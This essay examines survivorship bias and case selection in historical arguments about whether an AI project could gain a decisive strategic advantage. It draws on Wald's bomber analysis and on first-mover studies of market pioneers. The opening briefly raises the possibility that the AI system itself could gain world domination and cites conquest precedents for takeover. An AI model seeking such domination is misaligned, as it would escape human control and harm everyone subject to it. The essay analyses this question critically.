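# Survivorship bias in historical evidence for decisive strategic advantage

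## Decisive strategic advantage, first movers and missing failures

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he asked whether a single artificial intelligence project could get far enough ahead of the others to dictate the future. The winner might be a state, a company or the AI system itself.

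Politicians now talk in similar terms. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged the US government to race for artificial general intelligence (AI at least as good as the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks) with a programme like the Manhattan Project, and Donald Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite both as signs of an American belief that the race has already begun. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect a rival's nuclear deterrent even against a superintelligent opponent, and other doubters who expect spies to wipe out any lead.

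Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage is very demanding. An AI could outperform all of humanity combined and still give nobody such an advantage if many separate owners each ran their own copy. Katja Grace (2014) makes this point in *Superintelligence 7*, her notes for an online reading group on the book, and adds that new technologies usually end up spread among many owners. In a dissenting passage in the same notes, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought such a jump conceivable but unlikely.

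Other writers use different terms for much the same idea. In an essay written at the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz cites "robust military superiority", from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and "decisive economic and military advantage", from former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how rival governments might react to an American lead, adds the condition that the holder must be able to keep its position indefinitely, which Bostrom's short definition leaves open. The paper also calls it far from clear that anyone could gain such an advantage.

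Whether one project gains a decisive strategic advantage depends heavily on the speed of AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an essay on how someone might gain such an advantage, puts a fast takeoff at hours to weeks and a slow one at months to years. In a fast takeoff, a project with a few months' lead could finish before its nearest rival had started. In a slow one, several projects would be in takeoff at once, and none need be far ahead. Bostrom's ranges are wider, according to the reading-group notes in *Superintelligence 6*: minutes to days for fast, months or years for moderate, and decades or centuries for slow.

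### Why the argument needs history

No AI has yet given anyone a decisive strategic advantage, so people have looked to history for similar cases to judge whether one could. The first research project listed in Grace's notes was to find out when anyone had gained such an advantage on a smaller scale than the whole world. Readers suggested the Manhattan Project and the Spanish conquests in the Americas. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) later based a full argument about AI on those conquests.

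Nuclear weapons have received the most sustained attention. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes studies that use the nuclear age as a precedent for a technology forcing states to rethink their strategy while the whole world was at risk. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* draws its close analogue from the start of the Cold War, when only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them.

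Sceptics also draw on history. Mateusz cites Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was by every measure the stronger side but failed to get the political result it wanted. Christiano objects that, historically, new technologies have typically spread through the whole world, or at least through a country or a wartime coalition, before a small group could do much with them alone.

So both camps reason from cases that people remembered and thought worth citing, not from a random sample. A successful conquest leaves an empire, chronicles and a large modern literature, while an expedition that vanished may leave only a line in a port register or no record at all.

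### The bombers that did not come back

Survivorship bias is the error of studying only the cases that lasted long enough for someone to record them. The standard illustration comes from Abraham Wald, a mathematician in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University during the Second World War. In the popular version, the air force wants to put armour where its returning bombers have the most holes, and Wald tells the officers to put it where there are no holes, because planes hit there did not return.

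Wald's reasoning is well attested, though his confrontation with the officers is not. In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, Casselman went through the surviving documents and found little support for that scene. Wald's memoranda are dry and technical, and they contain no advice to the military. Casselman admitted in a postscript that his indignation had been "overblown", after the statistician Stephen Stigler pointed him to a note by W. Allen Wallis, who directed the group. Wallis recalled that the military was inclined to protect the parts that showed the most hits on returning planes. Wald assumed, on good evidence, that enemy fire struck all parts of a plane evenly, so if the surviving planes had few holes in a part, a hit there tended to be fatal.

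The memoranda themselves, which the Center for Naval Analyses reprinted in 1980 as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, mostly deal with the related problem of estimating how likely a single hit is to bring a plane down. In Wald's worked example, 400 planes fly a mission and 380 return. Of those, 320 have no hits, 32 have one, 20 have two, 4 have three, 2 have four and 2 have five. None of the 102 hits on the returning planes was fatal, so anybody who looked only at these planes would have to conclude that hits don't bring planes down.

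Wald got round this with two assumptions, that every lost plane went down to enemy fire and that each hit was equally dangerous. Call the chance of surviving one hit *q*. A plane then survives two hits with probability *q*², three with *q*³, and so on. The planes that came home with two hits make up 0.05 of the total, so 0.05/*q*² is the share that would have taken two hits if the enemy had been firing dummy bullets. Do the same for every number of hits, and the shares must add up to 0.20, the proportion of all planes that took any hit at all:

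0.08/*q* + 0.05/*q*² + 0.01/*q*³ + 0.005/*q*⁴ + 0.005/*q*⁵ = 0.20

The solution is *q* ≈ 0.85, so each hit had about a 15% chance of bringing the plane down. Wald calculated this without examining any wrecks. The Center for Naval Analyses reports that analysts later applied his method to data from the Korean and Vietnam wars.

He could do it because he knew that 400 planes had taken off. Without that number, he couldn't have used the equation to infer anything about the missing twenty. Someone who argues from famous conquests or famous weapons usually lacks the equivalent number. They can describe the successes well but don't know how many attempts there were.

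### Choosing cases and counting them

Survivorship bias is a form of selection on the outcome, which means choosing cases because they had the outcome being studied. The political scientist Barbara Geddes, in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, described this as a settled habit in her field, where scholars who want to understand revolution pick one or more revolutions and study them closely. A hypothetical researcher who found a failed harvest before each of ten revolutions would learn little about whether failed harvests lead to revolution until she also looked at the bad years in which nobody revolted.

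Survivorship bias occurs when failures drop out of the record before anyone chooses which cases to study. In other cases, the failures are on record but the researcher doesn't look them up. This second problem is much easier to fix. Sceptics can make the same mistake, because a list made up only of great powers that lost small wars selects on the outcome as much as a list of conquerors does.

Wald's mission also illustrates the remaining terms. A reference class is the set of past cases used to estimate how likely an outcome is in a new case. Suppose a pilot estimates her chance of going down on her next flight, using all the planes on this mission as her reference class. The denominator is the number of cases in which the outcome could have occurred, whether or not it did, which here is 400. The base rate is the share of those cases in which it did occur, here 20 out of 400, or 5%. But if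 she has just felt a shell strike the wing, the better reference class is the planes that took at least one hit. Of those 80 planes, the same 20 went down, so the base rate is 25%.

Both figures are correct answers to different questions, and much of the argument about historical evidence is about which question to ask. Collier and Mahoney observe in *Insights and Pitfalls* that disputes over selection bias often get stuck on disagreement about the right frame of comparison. Choosing a frame is harder for decisive strategic advantage than it was for the pilot. According to the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry, the idea is relative to its time, since a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. A sixteenth-century expedition and a twentieth-century bomb programme may therefore not belong in the same comparison class.

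In casual argument, people tend to cite successes without giving the number of attempts. One reader who replied to Grace in 2014 wrote that a few hundred men conquering a large empire was no fluke because it had happened at least twice, but didn't say out of how many attempts.

### What business research can lend

There is one field in which researchers have already been through all this with a question of the same shape. First-mover advantage is the better performance that a firm, state or project gains from having been first. (The phrase also has a looser use. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND study of whether early AI leads fade or compound, applies it to the temporary lead itself.)

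Marvin Lieberman's encyclopedia entry *first mover advantage* (2010) sets out what a pioneering firm needs for its position to last. It may have technology that it can keep proprietary through patents, secrecy or moving quickly down the learning curve. It may acquire scarce resources before its rivals, or win customers who would find it costly to switch. Its product may also become more useful as more people join. *First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988) lists the advantages of entering later. Followers can free-ride on the pioneer's spending and wait until it is clear which technology works and what customers want. New technology may give them another way into the market, and the incumbent may be too inflexible to respond.

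In the 1970s and early 1980s, few people weighed the two lists against each other. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* reports that business schools taught "be first" as fact and consultants sold it. Lieberman and Montgomery's 1988 review of the existing research found loose definitions, inconsistent methods and samples of "pioneers" that included many firms that had entered after the real pioneer collapsed. Hundreds of studies followed, including one that found that nearly half of market pioneers had failed and dropped out of sight. Lieberman now says that some of the questions he and Montgomery raised "perhaps cannot be resolved".

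That history makes the field useful to people arguing about AI. Many competent researchers asked whether being first gives a firm an advantage, answered with confidence, and then discovered that part of their answer came from how they had collected their cases. Lieberman's encyclopedia entry explains that the available data, or people's memories, may go back only as far as the first firm that succeeded. He also warns of a problem that better records would not solve. A pioneer may do well because it was already a very capable firm, and it may have reached the market first for the same reason. Much the same could be true of a state that acquires a new weapon before its neighbours.

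Market share measures what customers buy, and it is very weak evidence of power over rivals. A company with most of a market cannot disarm its competitors or forbid them to do research. Firms also compete under a government that enforces contracts and stops them from destroying each other's factories, while states have no such authority above them. Christiano made a related point in the discussion under Grace's notes. He thought an economically dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets taken by force than to start seizing the world's resources and get away with it.

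Firms and states also respond differently to losing. A beaten firm closes or sells up, but a state that expects to lose can look for allies or steal the leader's designs, and may attack first if it is frightened enough. *Demonstrating Restraint* considers the possibility that a government would accept a risk of nuclear war to avoid being at a rival's mercy.

Many of these differences make domination harder for a state than a market lead is for a firm. But followers in business studies are always free to enter the market later, and a truly decisive advantage would remove that freedom. The failure rate of pioneering firms therefore cannot be used as either a high or a low estimate of the chances of a leading state or AI project, although the same mistakes in method can occur when studying either subject.

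Two questions remain for the AI debate. The first is which of its historical analogies are distorted by missing failures, loose definitions or a convenient measure of success. The second is how to choose comparison cases without settling the answer in advance. Showing that an analogy is bad does not show that its conclusion is false. As Christiano argued in 2014, anyone who expects AI to produce a decisive strategic advantage has to explain why it is an unusual technology, and the explanation might be right even if every precedent offered for it fails.

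## What leaving out failed pioneers does to the estimate

In the 1980s, researchers studying how well pioneering firms could expect to do usually used PIMS (Profit Impact of Market Strategies), a database in which companies reported on their individual business units. *First-Mover Advantages from Pioneering New Markets* (Robinson, Kalyanaram and Urban, 1994) gives average market shares for the mature businesses in the database. Across 371 consumer goods businesses, pioneers averaged 29%, early followers 17% and late entrants 12%. Across 1,209 industrial goods businesses, the averages were 29%, 21% and 15%. More than four-fifths of the consumer goods pioneers had been in their markets for at least 20 years.

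A second database, ASSESSOR, gave a similar result. Glen Urban and his colleagues used it in 1986 to study 129 brands of packaged goods and found that a brand's share, relative to the pioneer's, was roughly one divided by the square root of its place in the order of entry. The second brand could expect about 71% of the pioneer's share, the third 58% and the fourth about half. In a category with five brands, the pioneer would hold about 31% of the market, which is close to the PIMS figure.

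MIT Sloan Management Review's *First to Market, First to Fail?* calls it impressive that two independent databases, collected by different methods, agree so well. But both came from surveys of surviving firms, so comparing them could expose an error in one but not an error they share, such as the omission of failed pioneers. Urban's team considered that a pioneer might fail after a rival arrived, but they knew of no such case in their categories.

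Leaving out failures can also create the appearance of growth. In Mary Lambkin's PIMS figures from 1988, pioneers among start-up businesses held an average of 24% of their markets, while pioneers among slightly older businesses held 33%. Pioneers may gain share as they age, but the average would also rise if none of them did and the weakest ones closed.

### A count that includes the dead firms

In *Pioneer Advantage*, Golder and Tellis (1993) looked for the market pioneer in 50 product categories, meaning the first firm to sell in a new category, whether or not it had survived. They used accounts written while each market was forming, because a survey would miss firms that had failed, and the staff of a dominant company may sincerely believe that it came first. They took usable information from 450 articles in 25 periodicals and from 125 books, preferred writers with no stake in the matter,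 and looked for a second source to confirm the first.

One of their examples shows why the date of a source matters. In the 1960s, the magazine *Financial World* described Howard Johnson's as the "pioneer in restaurant franchising" and the world's biggest chain of highway restaurants. A modern reader would think of McDonald's.

In 14 of the 50 categories, including soap, flour and paint, the trade was too old for anyone to identify the first seller. That left 36 pioneers in three samples. The first sample covered 17 consumer categories, most of them fairly recent, such as microwave ovens and light beer. The results surprised Golder and Tellis, so they drew two more samples that should have favored pioneers. They took 12 categories from an *Advertising Age* list of 25 brands that led their markets in 1923, 19 of which still led in 1983. The third sample was seven categories with a famous supposed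 pioneer, such as Xerox or Polaroid.

They counted a pioneer as a failure if it had stopped selling in the category under its original brand name. A failed pioneer had a market share of zero.

| Sample | Pioneers | Failed | Mean market share | Still market leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly recent consumer categories | 17 | 9 (53%) | 6% | 1 |
| Categories with long-lasting leaders | 12 | 6 (50%) | 10% | 1 |
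| Categories with famous pioneers | 7 | 2 (29%) | 21% | 2 |
| All | 36 | 17 (47%) | 10% | 4 (11%) |

These results differ greatly from the PIMS data, in which almost half of all pioneers led their markets. The four pioneers that still led in Golder and Tellis's data were Crisco in vegetable shortening, Coca-Cola in cola, RCA in colour television and Bell in telephones. Golder and Tellis thought that only Crisco clearly owed its position to being first. Bell, for instance, came to dominate only after it settled a patent dispute with Western Union by giving up 20% of its revenues for 17 years.

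Pioneers did much worse in durable goods, where 67% failed, than in non-durable goods, where 28% did. Golder and Tellis attribute this to faster technological change in durables. The age of the category made little difference. 50% of pioneers failed in categories that began before the Second World War, compared with 44% in later ones.

The three samples also serve as a small test of how case selection affects the results. The researchers, definitions and kinds of source were the same throughout, but the failure rate fell from 53% to 29% and the mean share more than tripled when the sample changed from ordinary categories to famous ones. Seven categories are too few to support much by themselves, but selecting on the outcome would be expected to change the results in this direction. Somebody who lists well-known conquests is choosing cases in much the same way as Golder and Tellis chose their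 third sample, usually without a sample of ordinary cases for comparison.

The 36 categories are also a small sample, and they were not chosen at random. But a separate study points to similarly low figures. Abel (1995), in *First Mover or Follower Advantage in a Dynamic Market*, examined 52 consumer and industrial categories and found that only 7.7% of first entrants (four firms) were still market leaders. First entrants' mean market share was 4.3%, less than half of what Golder and Tellis found.

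### How much of the gap comes from missing failures

Because a firm that has left the market has a share of zero, the average for all pioneers follows from two numbers:

mean share of all pioneers = survival rate × mean share of surviving pioneers

Golder and Tellis found that 19 of their 36 pioneers had survived, a rate of 0.53, and that the survivors had an average market share of 19%. The failed pioneers had none, so the mean for all 36 is 0.53 × 19%, or about 10%. A researcher who had looked only at the survivors would have reported 19%, nearly twice that.

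The size of this error depends entirely on the survival rate. The survivors' average is only about a tenth too high if nine pioneers in ten survive, but it is ten times the true average if one in ten does. A researcher who doesn't know the survival rate can't tell how large the error is, however carefully she has measured the survivors.

The formula also helps explain the gap between the old estimate of about 30% and the new one of 10%. If Golder and Tellis had counted only the pioneers that survived, their estimate would have been 19% instead of 10%, which accounts for 9 of the 20 points. They thought the other 11 points probably came from how the databases had identified pioneers, since PIMS accepted any business that called itself "one of the pioneers".

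"Roughly half" is a loose figure because it depends on which correction comes first. Applying the survival rate first lowers the databases' 30% to about 16%, so the missing failures account for 14 of the 20 points and how pioneers were identified accounts for only 6. In either order, correcting only one fault would still leave an estimate well above 10%.

### Followers fail too

A mean share of 10% is an estimate of how well pioneers do. To judge whether a firm gains anything by being first, one also has to know how followers do. These two questions are easy to confuse. In a later book, which MarketingProfs excerpted, Tellis and Golder wrote that pioneers "mostly fail", and Lieberman told UCLA Anderson Review that "on balance, first-movers don't do well". Both statements could be true even if followers did worse.

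Golder and Tellis cite a 1982 study by the consultants Booz, Allen & Hamilton that put the failure rate for new products in general at 33 to 35%, so the pioneers' 47% failure rate should not all be blamed on going first. Golder and Tellis did not measure a failure rate for ordinary followers. The later entrants they tracked had already become market leaders, so unsurprisingly few of them had failed.

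PIMS omitted failed followers as well as failed pioneers. Its average market shares for industrial goods, 29% for pioneers and 21% for early followers, are therefore both too high for all entrants. The 8-point gap between them might be too large, too small or about right, and it is too large only if including the failed firms would lower the pioneers' average by more points than the followers'.

Robinson and Min (2002) collected survival rates for both pioneers and early followers. They used the *Thomas Register of American Manufacturers*, an annual national buying guide that lists firms by product, to find industrial goods first listed in the 1960s, 1970s or 1980s. The first manufacturer listed for a product was the pioneer. The next firm to appear, along with any others that entered in the same year, was an early follower. Robinson and Min excluded markets in which several firms appeared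 in the first year. They counted a firm as gone only when both its name and its address had disappeared from the category, so that a firm that only changed its name or moved would still count as surviving.

The resulting sample had 167 pioneers and 267 early followers. After five years, 87% of the pioneers and 70% of the followers were still in the market. After ten years, 66% and 48% were, so about a third of the pioneers and more than half of the followers had left.

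Part of the pioneers' better survival record came from their time alone in the market. When Robinson and Min measured both groups from the arrival of the first follower, the difference in ten-year survival rates fell from 18 percentage points to 7. In a simple comparison, that difference could have been due to chance, but being first still had a statistically significant effect after they controlled for factors such as firm size and industry growth.

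As an illustration, suppose that these ten-year survival rates applied to the businesses in the PIMS industrial sample, and count every failure as a share of zero:

Pioneers: 0.66 × 29% ≈ 19%

Early followers: 0.48 × 21% ≈ 10%

Adding the failures lowers the pioneers' average share by 10 points, so the original level was badly inflated. But it also makes being first look slightly better, because the gap between the groups widens from 8 points to about 9, and the ratio of the pioneers' share to the followers' rises more sharply, from 1.4 to 1.9.

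The 9-point figure is only illustrative, because the two datasets define pioneers differently and most PIMS businesses were much older than ten years. It also depends on the survival rates. If 48% of pioneers and 66% of followers survived, rather than the reverse, both groups would average about 14% and the pioneers would have no lead. The illustration shows only that leaving out failures can greatly distort a group's average without greatly distorting the difference between groups, which may be why a 1997 meta-analysis by VanderWerf and Mahon found little effect of survivor bias on whether studies reported an advantage.

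Arguments from conquest need the same distinction between a success rate and a comparison of success rates. If historians discovered dozens of forgotten expeditions in which a small, well-armed force failed, they would have to lower any estimate of how often such forces win. They still wouldn't know whether better weapons had helped until they had also counted what happened to similar forces without them. The claim that the leading AI project will probably gain a decisive strategic advantage depends on the success rate, so missing failures can weaken it. They may do less damage, or none, to the more modest claim that a lead improves a project's chances.

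### New products and really new products

Other studies of survival disagree. Robinson and colleagues reported in their 1994 survey that pioneers lasted at least as long as later entrants in pharmaceuticals and packaged goods. Order of entry made no difference to survival in 39 chemical product industries, but in medical imaging, later entrants survived longer. Lieberman and Montgomery reviewed the evidence again in *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, a 2012 handbook chapter, and called it "very mixed".

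They suggested that some of the variation comes from the firms' different goals. Founders of a technology start-up often hope to sell it to a larger company, whereas a multinational that opens a business in China usually means to stay. A researcher who counts names in a directory will record a failure when a pioneer disappears because somebody bought it, even if its owners were delighted with the price.

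Min's Purdue dissertation, *Order of market entry and survival risk in really new versus incremental innovation*, examines another source of variation, how new the product is. A firm with an incrementally new product has a fair idea of what customers want and whether it can make the product work, but a firm with a really new one may know neither. In incremental markets, 184 pioneers had significantly higher survival rates than 298 early followers. In really new markets, 55 pioneers did no better than 101 early followers.

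The second comparison is less secure than the first, because a modest difference in either direction could easily go undetected among so few firms. The absence of an advantage also does not mean that the pioneers did worse. If the two groups survived at equal rates, adding the failed firms would shrink the gap between their market shares in percentage points but leave the ratio unchanged.

Still, the split matters when using an average. Min's data include more than three times as many pioneers in incremental markets as in really new ones. Someone who pooled them all could report that pioneers survive better, even though the evidence for this came from incremental markets. Writers on AI takeoff expect AI to be very unlike earlier technologies, so they would need to check whether a historical average likewise draws most of its cases from ordinary improvements in weapons or industry.

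### Categories that never took off

All these studies count firms in product categories that lasted. Golder and Tellis chose only well-established categories, and they expected that pioneers of unsuccessful ones had fared even worse. Robinson and Min found new markets by comparing editions of the *Thomas Register* that were ten or even twenty years apart. This saved much work but missed products that appeared and quickly vanished in between. Every market in their sample had survived at least a decade.

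Leaving out failed pioneers can distort the comparison with followers as well as the pioneers' own average. When a product fails, a second firm may never enter the market, so the pioneer bears the whole loss. In the illustration above, about 110 of the 167 pioneers survived. Adding only about 150 pioneers whose products found no buyers and attracted no followers would bring the pioneers' average down to the followers' 10% and remove their lead. The real number of such pioneers is unknown, and could be 15 or 1,500.

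Amihai Glazer's 1985 study of Iowa newspapers from 1836 to 1976 provides some evidence that this happens. Golder and Tellis report that the first newspaper outlasted the second in successful markets, but that the two lasted equally long when Glazer also included markets where newspapers had failed.

Some would-be pioneers never reached the market. A company that spent its money on a prototype and closed would not appear in a buying guide. Robinson and colleagues knew of no direct research on how often firms fail while trying to launch the first product of its kind. They expected this to be much harder than late entry, because a late entrant can use proven technology and ask customers about a product they have already seen.

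Golder and Tellis conceded that the firms they identified as pioneers might not have been first. An earlier firm could have sold the product and left no trace in the books and magazines they read. They argued that any such firm had probably failed, since a survivor would have advertised that it was the original, and so a complete record would contain more failures than theirs. This is a reasonable guess about the direction of the remaining error, but it doesn't show how large the error is. Lieberman told UCLA Anderson Review that he considers the problem of accounting for failed pioneers still unresolved.

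## Who counts as a pioneer

Missing failures explain only part of the gap between the old estimates of pioneers' market share and the 10% that Golder and Tellis found. The rest probably comes from which firms researchers called pioneers. Marvin Lieberman asked colleagues at Northwestern University what they understood by "first-mover advantage" before he and David Montgomery wrote their 1988 review. Lieberman and Montgomery (1998) recall in *First-Mover (Dis)Advantages* that the answers differed even more widely than the two of them had in their arguments over lunch.

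In the PIMS data, someone in each business classified it as an early follower, a late entrant or "one of the pioneers in first developing such products or services". Golder and Tellis report that 52% of businesses chose the pioneer label, including several competitors in the same market. For comparison, the ASSESSOR database averaged 3.6 brands per category, so with one pioneer in each category, only 28% of its brands could have been pioneers.

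A loose label could understate the advantage of being first rather than exaggerate it. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that PIMS usually has more than one pioneer per market, but they treat this as random error, which tends to weaken a statistical result. If followers were labeled pioneers by chance, the measured advantage would be smaller than the true one.

That defence fails if successful followers are the ones most likely to call themselves pioneers. In an invented market with five main firms, the true pioneer has 10% of sales, one follower has 30%, and the other three followers have 10% each. The pioneer is behind the followers' average of 15%. If the biggest follower also calls itself a pioneer, the two "pioneers" average 20% and the remaining followers 10%, so pioneers appear to do twice as well as followers.

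### How winners inherit the title

The person filling in the survey may have joined the company decades after the product first appeared, and may know only the company's own version of its history. "Time clouds the facts and success feeds the legend," Golder and Tellis write. According to the book excerpt in MarketingProfs, successful late entrants can call themselves pioneers because nobody remembers the real ones, which have often gone out of business. A failed pioneer therefore distorts the data in two ways, because its failure is left out and a later entrant's success can be counted as a pioneer's.

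Companies also have a commercial reason to claim to be pioneers. *Consumers' Perception and Misperception of Market Leadership and Market Pioneership* (2003) describes a household panel survey in which people generally rated a brand more highly if they believed it was the pioneer. Brands wrongly believed to be pioneers got the same benefits as the real ones. Apple's advertising drew on the popular belief that it had pioneered the personal computer, although MITS sold one first and Apple entered the market alongside dozens of other companies.

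Customers' memories are a poor check on such claims. Kamins, Alpert and Perner (2007), in *How do consumers know which brand is the market leader*, studied how people decide which brand came first. Most inferred it from their general expectations about brands. Those who relied on memory were especially confident, and especially inaccurate about which brand was the pioneer. The study looked at consumers rather than managers answering PIMS, so it is only indirect evidence about the database, but it gives a reason to doubt that confident respondents are reliable.

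### Four ways of being first

Even with perfect records, a researcher would have to decide what a firm must be first to do to count as a pioneer. Golder and Tellis use four labels, which can apply to different organisations, as the early history of mainframe computers shows.

| Label | Meaning | Mainframe computers |
|---|---|---|
| Inventor | Develops patents or important technologies for a new category | Many firms, much of the work dating from the Second World War |
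| Product pioneer | Builds the first working model | The University of Pennsylvania, with ENIAC |
| Market pioneer | Makes the first sale | Remington Rand, which sold a Univac to the US Census Bureau in 1951 |
| Early leader | Has the largest market share in the early growth phase | IBM, which made its first sale in 1953 and dominated by 1955 |

In mainframes, IBM fits Golder and Tellis's definition of an early leader, though they do not formally name it as one. People can cite the mainframe market as evidence that the first mover wins or that it loses, depending on whether they count IBM or Remington Rand as the first mover.

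The definition of "pioneer" can reverse a study's result even when nobody has made a factual mistake. Bell Labs had a working model of a colour television in 1929, but RCA made the first sale in 1954. Golder and Tellis were studying market pioneers, so they counted colour television as one of the four categories in which the pioneer still led. If they had been studying product pioneers, they would have counted it as a case in which the pioneer lost.

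Other cases are plain mistakes. The ASSESSOR researchers identified Miller Lite, launched in 1975, as the first light beer, but Golder and Tellis found that Trommer's Red Letter had gone on sale 14 years earlier. Goodrich had been selling rubber for 29 years when the Goodyear company started in 1898. Many people think of Goodyear as the pioneer in rubber and tyres because Charles Goodyear discovered how to vulcanise rubber, but the company was only named after him, decades after his death.

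### The early leaders

Golder and Tellis suspected that early leaders had often been mistaken for pioneers in surveys, so they identified the early leader in each of their 36 categories. On average, these firms had entered the market 13 years after the pioneer. The delay averaged 19 years in categories that began before the Second World War and five years in later ones. The early leaders had an average market share of 28%. Only 8% of them had failed, and 53% still led their markets.

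The early leaders' record looks much more like that of the "pioneers" in PIMS, who averaged 29%, than that of the first sellers. The two remain similar without the failed early leaders, which a survey of surviving firms would have missed. Robinson and colleagues give the surviving early leaders' average as 30%.

The match suggests mislabelling but does not prove it. The PIMS and ASSESSOR data were proprietary, so Golder and Tellis could not count the errors in them. Two averages can also agree by chance. A market normally has only one first seller and one early leader, so early leaders are unlikely to account for all of the 52% of PIMS businesses that called themselves pioneers. Some were probably just early entrants that overstated their role.

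The figures for early leaders also don't show that a firm does better to wait, although Golder and Tellis suggest that letting others explore a market first may be worth considering. They attribute the early leaders' success to decisive entry and heavy investment, but a firm gets onto that list only by having already won a large share of the market. While their list of pioneers includes first sellers whether they succeeded or failed, the list of early leaders leaves out every firm that entered at the same time and invested just as heavily but failed to win a large share.

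Suppose that each early leader was one of ten firms that entered its category at about the same time, and that the other nine ended up with an average share of 2%. The average for all ten would be 4.6%, less than half of the pioneers' 10%. Nobody counted those other entrants, so the real average is unknown, and comparing the early leaders' 28% with the pioneers' 10% can't show whether waiting was a good strategy.

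The 8% failure rate for early leaders has a similar problem. A firm had to survive into the growth phase to count as an early leader, while a pioneer could fail at any time after its first sale. Golder and Tellis also note that in many categories, the early leader's own efforts may have started the growth phase. Where that happened, a researcher could not have identified the start of the growth phase or the early leader until that firm was already succeeding.

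The early-leader results are better evidence about whether firms keep a lead. About half of the firms that led in the early growth phase still led when Golder and Tellis did their study. Early leaders are also the closer comparison for decisive strategic advantage, because arguments about it are usually about the project that is furthest ahead, not the one that started first. But the "early leader" label is easier to assign in hindsight, so a fair count of leading projects or states would have to include those that were ahead for a while and then lost.

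### Did Xerox pioneer anything?

Critics of Golder and Tellis thought they had made the opposite mistake to PIMS by counting firms as pioneers that did not deserve the title. Robinson and colleagues argue that a firm should count as having entered a market only if it reached a competitive scale, since otherwise it never had a chance to gain the advantages of being first. Some earlier researchers had required national advertising or distribution. Trommer's Red Letter came from a small local brewer and was on sale for about six weeks, so it does seem strange to treat it as a fair test of whether being first in light beer is an advantage.

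But if a firm must reach a certain scale to count as a pioneer, researchers also have to count the firms that fell short. Robinson and colleagues would record Trommer's as a failed attempt to enter the market, which would move its failure from a group that Golder and Tellis had counted to one that nobody had counted.

A deeper disagreement is about how broadly to define a market. Golder and Tellis treated copying machines as one category, with 3M's Thermofax (1950) as the pioneer and Xerox (1959) as a late entrant. Lieberman and Montgomery replied in 1998 that Xerox could equally be called the pioneer of plain-paper copiers, and Thermofax the pioneer of an earlier generation that used coated paper. In their 2012 handbook chapter, they went further and called the classification of Xerox as a follower "inappropriate".

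There is a reasonable case that the Xerox 914 started a new category. According to Robinson and colleagues, coated-paper copies were a nuisance to use and cost 19 to 25 cents each, while the 914 made plain-paper copies for roughly 5 cents. People began copying things they would not have copied before. Golder and Tellis define a category as a group of products that consumers see as close substitutes. If office workers did not see plain-paper and coated-paper copies as close substitutes, Xerox had started a new category by that definition. But a cheaper and better product that takes its rivals' customers is usually a substitute for theirs.

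Robinson and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to eight of the 36 categories. They counted Miller Lite, Pampers, Kodak, Hershey, Xerox, Polaroid, Gillette and Singer as pioneers, which raised the number of pioneers that still led their markets from four (11%) to 12 (33%). In five cases, including Xerox, they narrowed the market. Kodak became the pioneer of cameras for amateurs, Hershey of chocolate bars (Whitman's had sold chocolate in blocks of a pound or more), Singer of sewing machines for home use, and Pampers of disposable nappies for home use, because parents had mostly used the older Chux brand when travelling.

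All eight firms were already the market leaders in Golder and Tellis's data, so every change was bound to improve the pioneers' record. Robinson and colleagues did not give a matching list of narrower markets whose first entrants had failed. They also kept the denominator at 36. If plain-paper copying is a separate market, then coated-paper copying is one too, and its pioneer also belongs in the count. Splitting all five categories in two would give 41 markets. If none of the older pioneers still led their own markets, 12 of the 41 pioneers, or 29%, would still be leaders.

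Golder and Tellis had anticipated the objection. They argued that if researchers may divide markets as finely as they like, the leader of every subcategory can count as its pioneer, and no evidence could show that pioneers lack an advantage. Their sample also included five fairly narrow categories, such as diet cola and dandruff shampoo, and pioneers did no better in those. By their classification, none of the five pioneers still led. But five cases are too few to settle the matter, and one of them, light beer, is disputed.

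Their own data show how much the choice of pioneer depends on how broadly a market is defined. Coca-Cola, with an entry date of 1886, appears both as the pioneer in cola and as a late entrant in soft drinks, where it overtook Vernors, a brand from 1866. It therefore counts once as evidence for a lasting pioneer advantage and once against it. Lieberman and Montgomery point out that markets can also be divided by place. In premium gin, Beefeater was the pioneer in the United States and Gordon's in Britain.

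### Choosing the label before the result

Nobody recognised plain-paper copying as a separate market when Xerox entered, and both sides in the Xerox dispute use this as evidence. In September 1959, *Business Week* reported that the company, then called Haloid, would face "plenty of competition" from the 30 or so manufacturers of copying machines. Golder and Tellis quote the article to show that Xerox was a follower. Robinson and colleagues say that even industry experts failed to see the new market coming, and conclude that a historian who relies on contemporary accounts can miss the start of a truly new category.

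They are probably right about that, but their solution is to draw a market's boundaries after customers have accepted the product. This may be the best way to explain why Xerox succeeded. It does not help anyone estimate in advance whether a pioneer will succeed, because a firm whose new kind of product fails is never counted as the pioneer of a market. An investor in 1959 who believed in first-mover advantage would have had no clear reason to choose Xerox over 3M.

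To estimate how often pioneers win, a researcher should define the market and decide which firms count as pioneers using only information that was available before the outcome. The researcher should write down what the market is, what counts as entering it, and how to treat near-ties before looking up who won. A narrow category is acceptable if people at the time already treated it as separate, or if the researcher divides the failures just as narrowly. Under this rule, Xerox counts as a follower in office copying, based on the *Business Week* article. That could change if earlier documents described plain-paper copying as a distinct market, but later sales are not grounds for reclassifying it.

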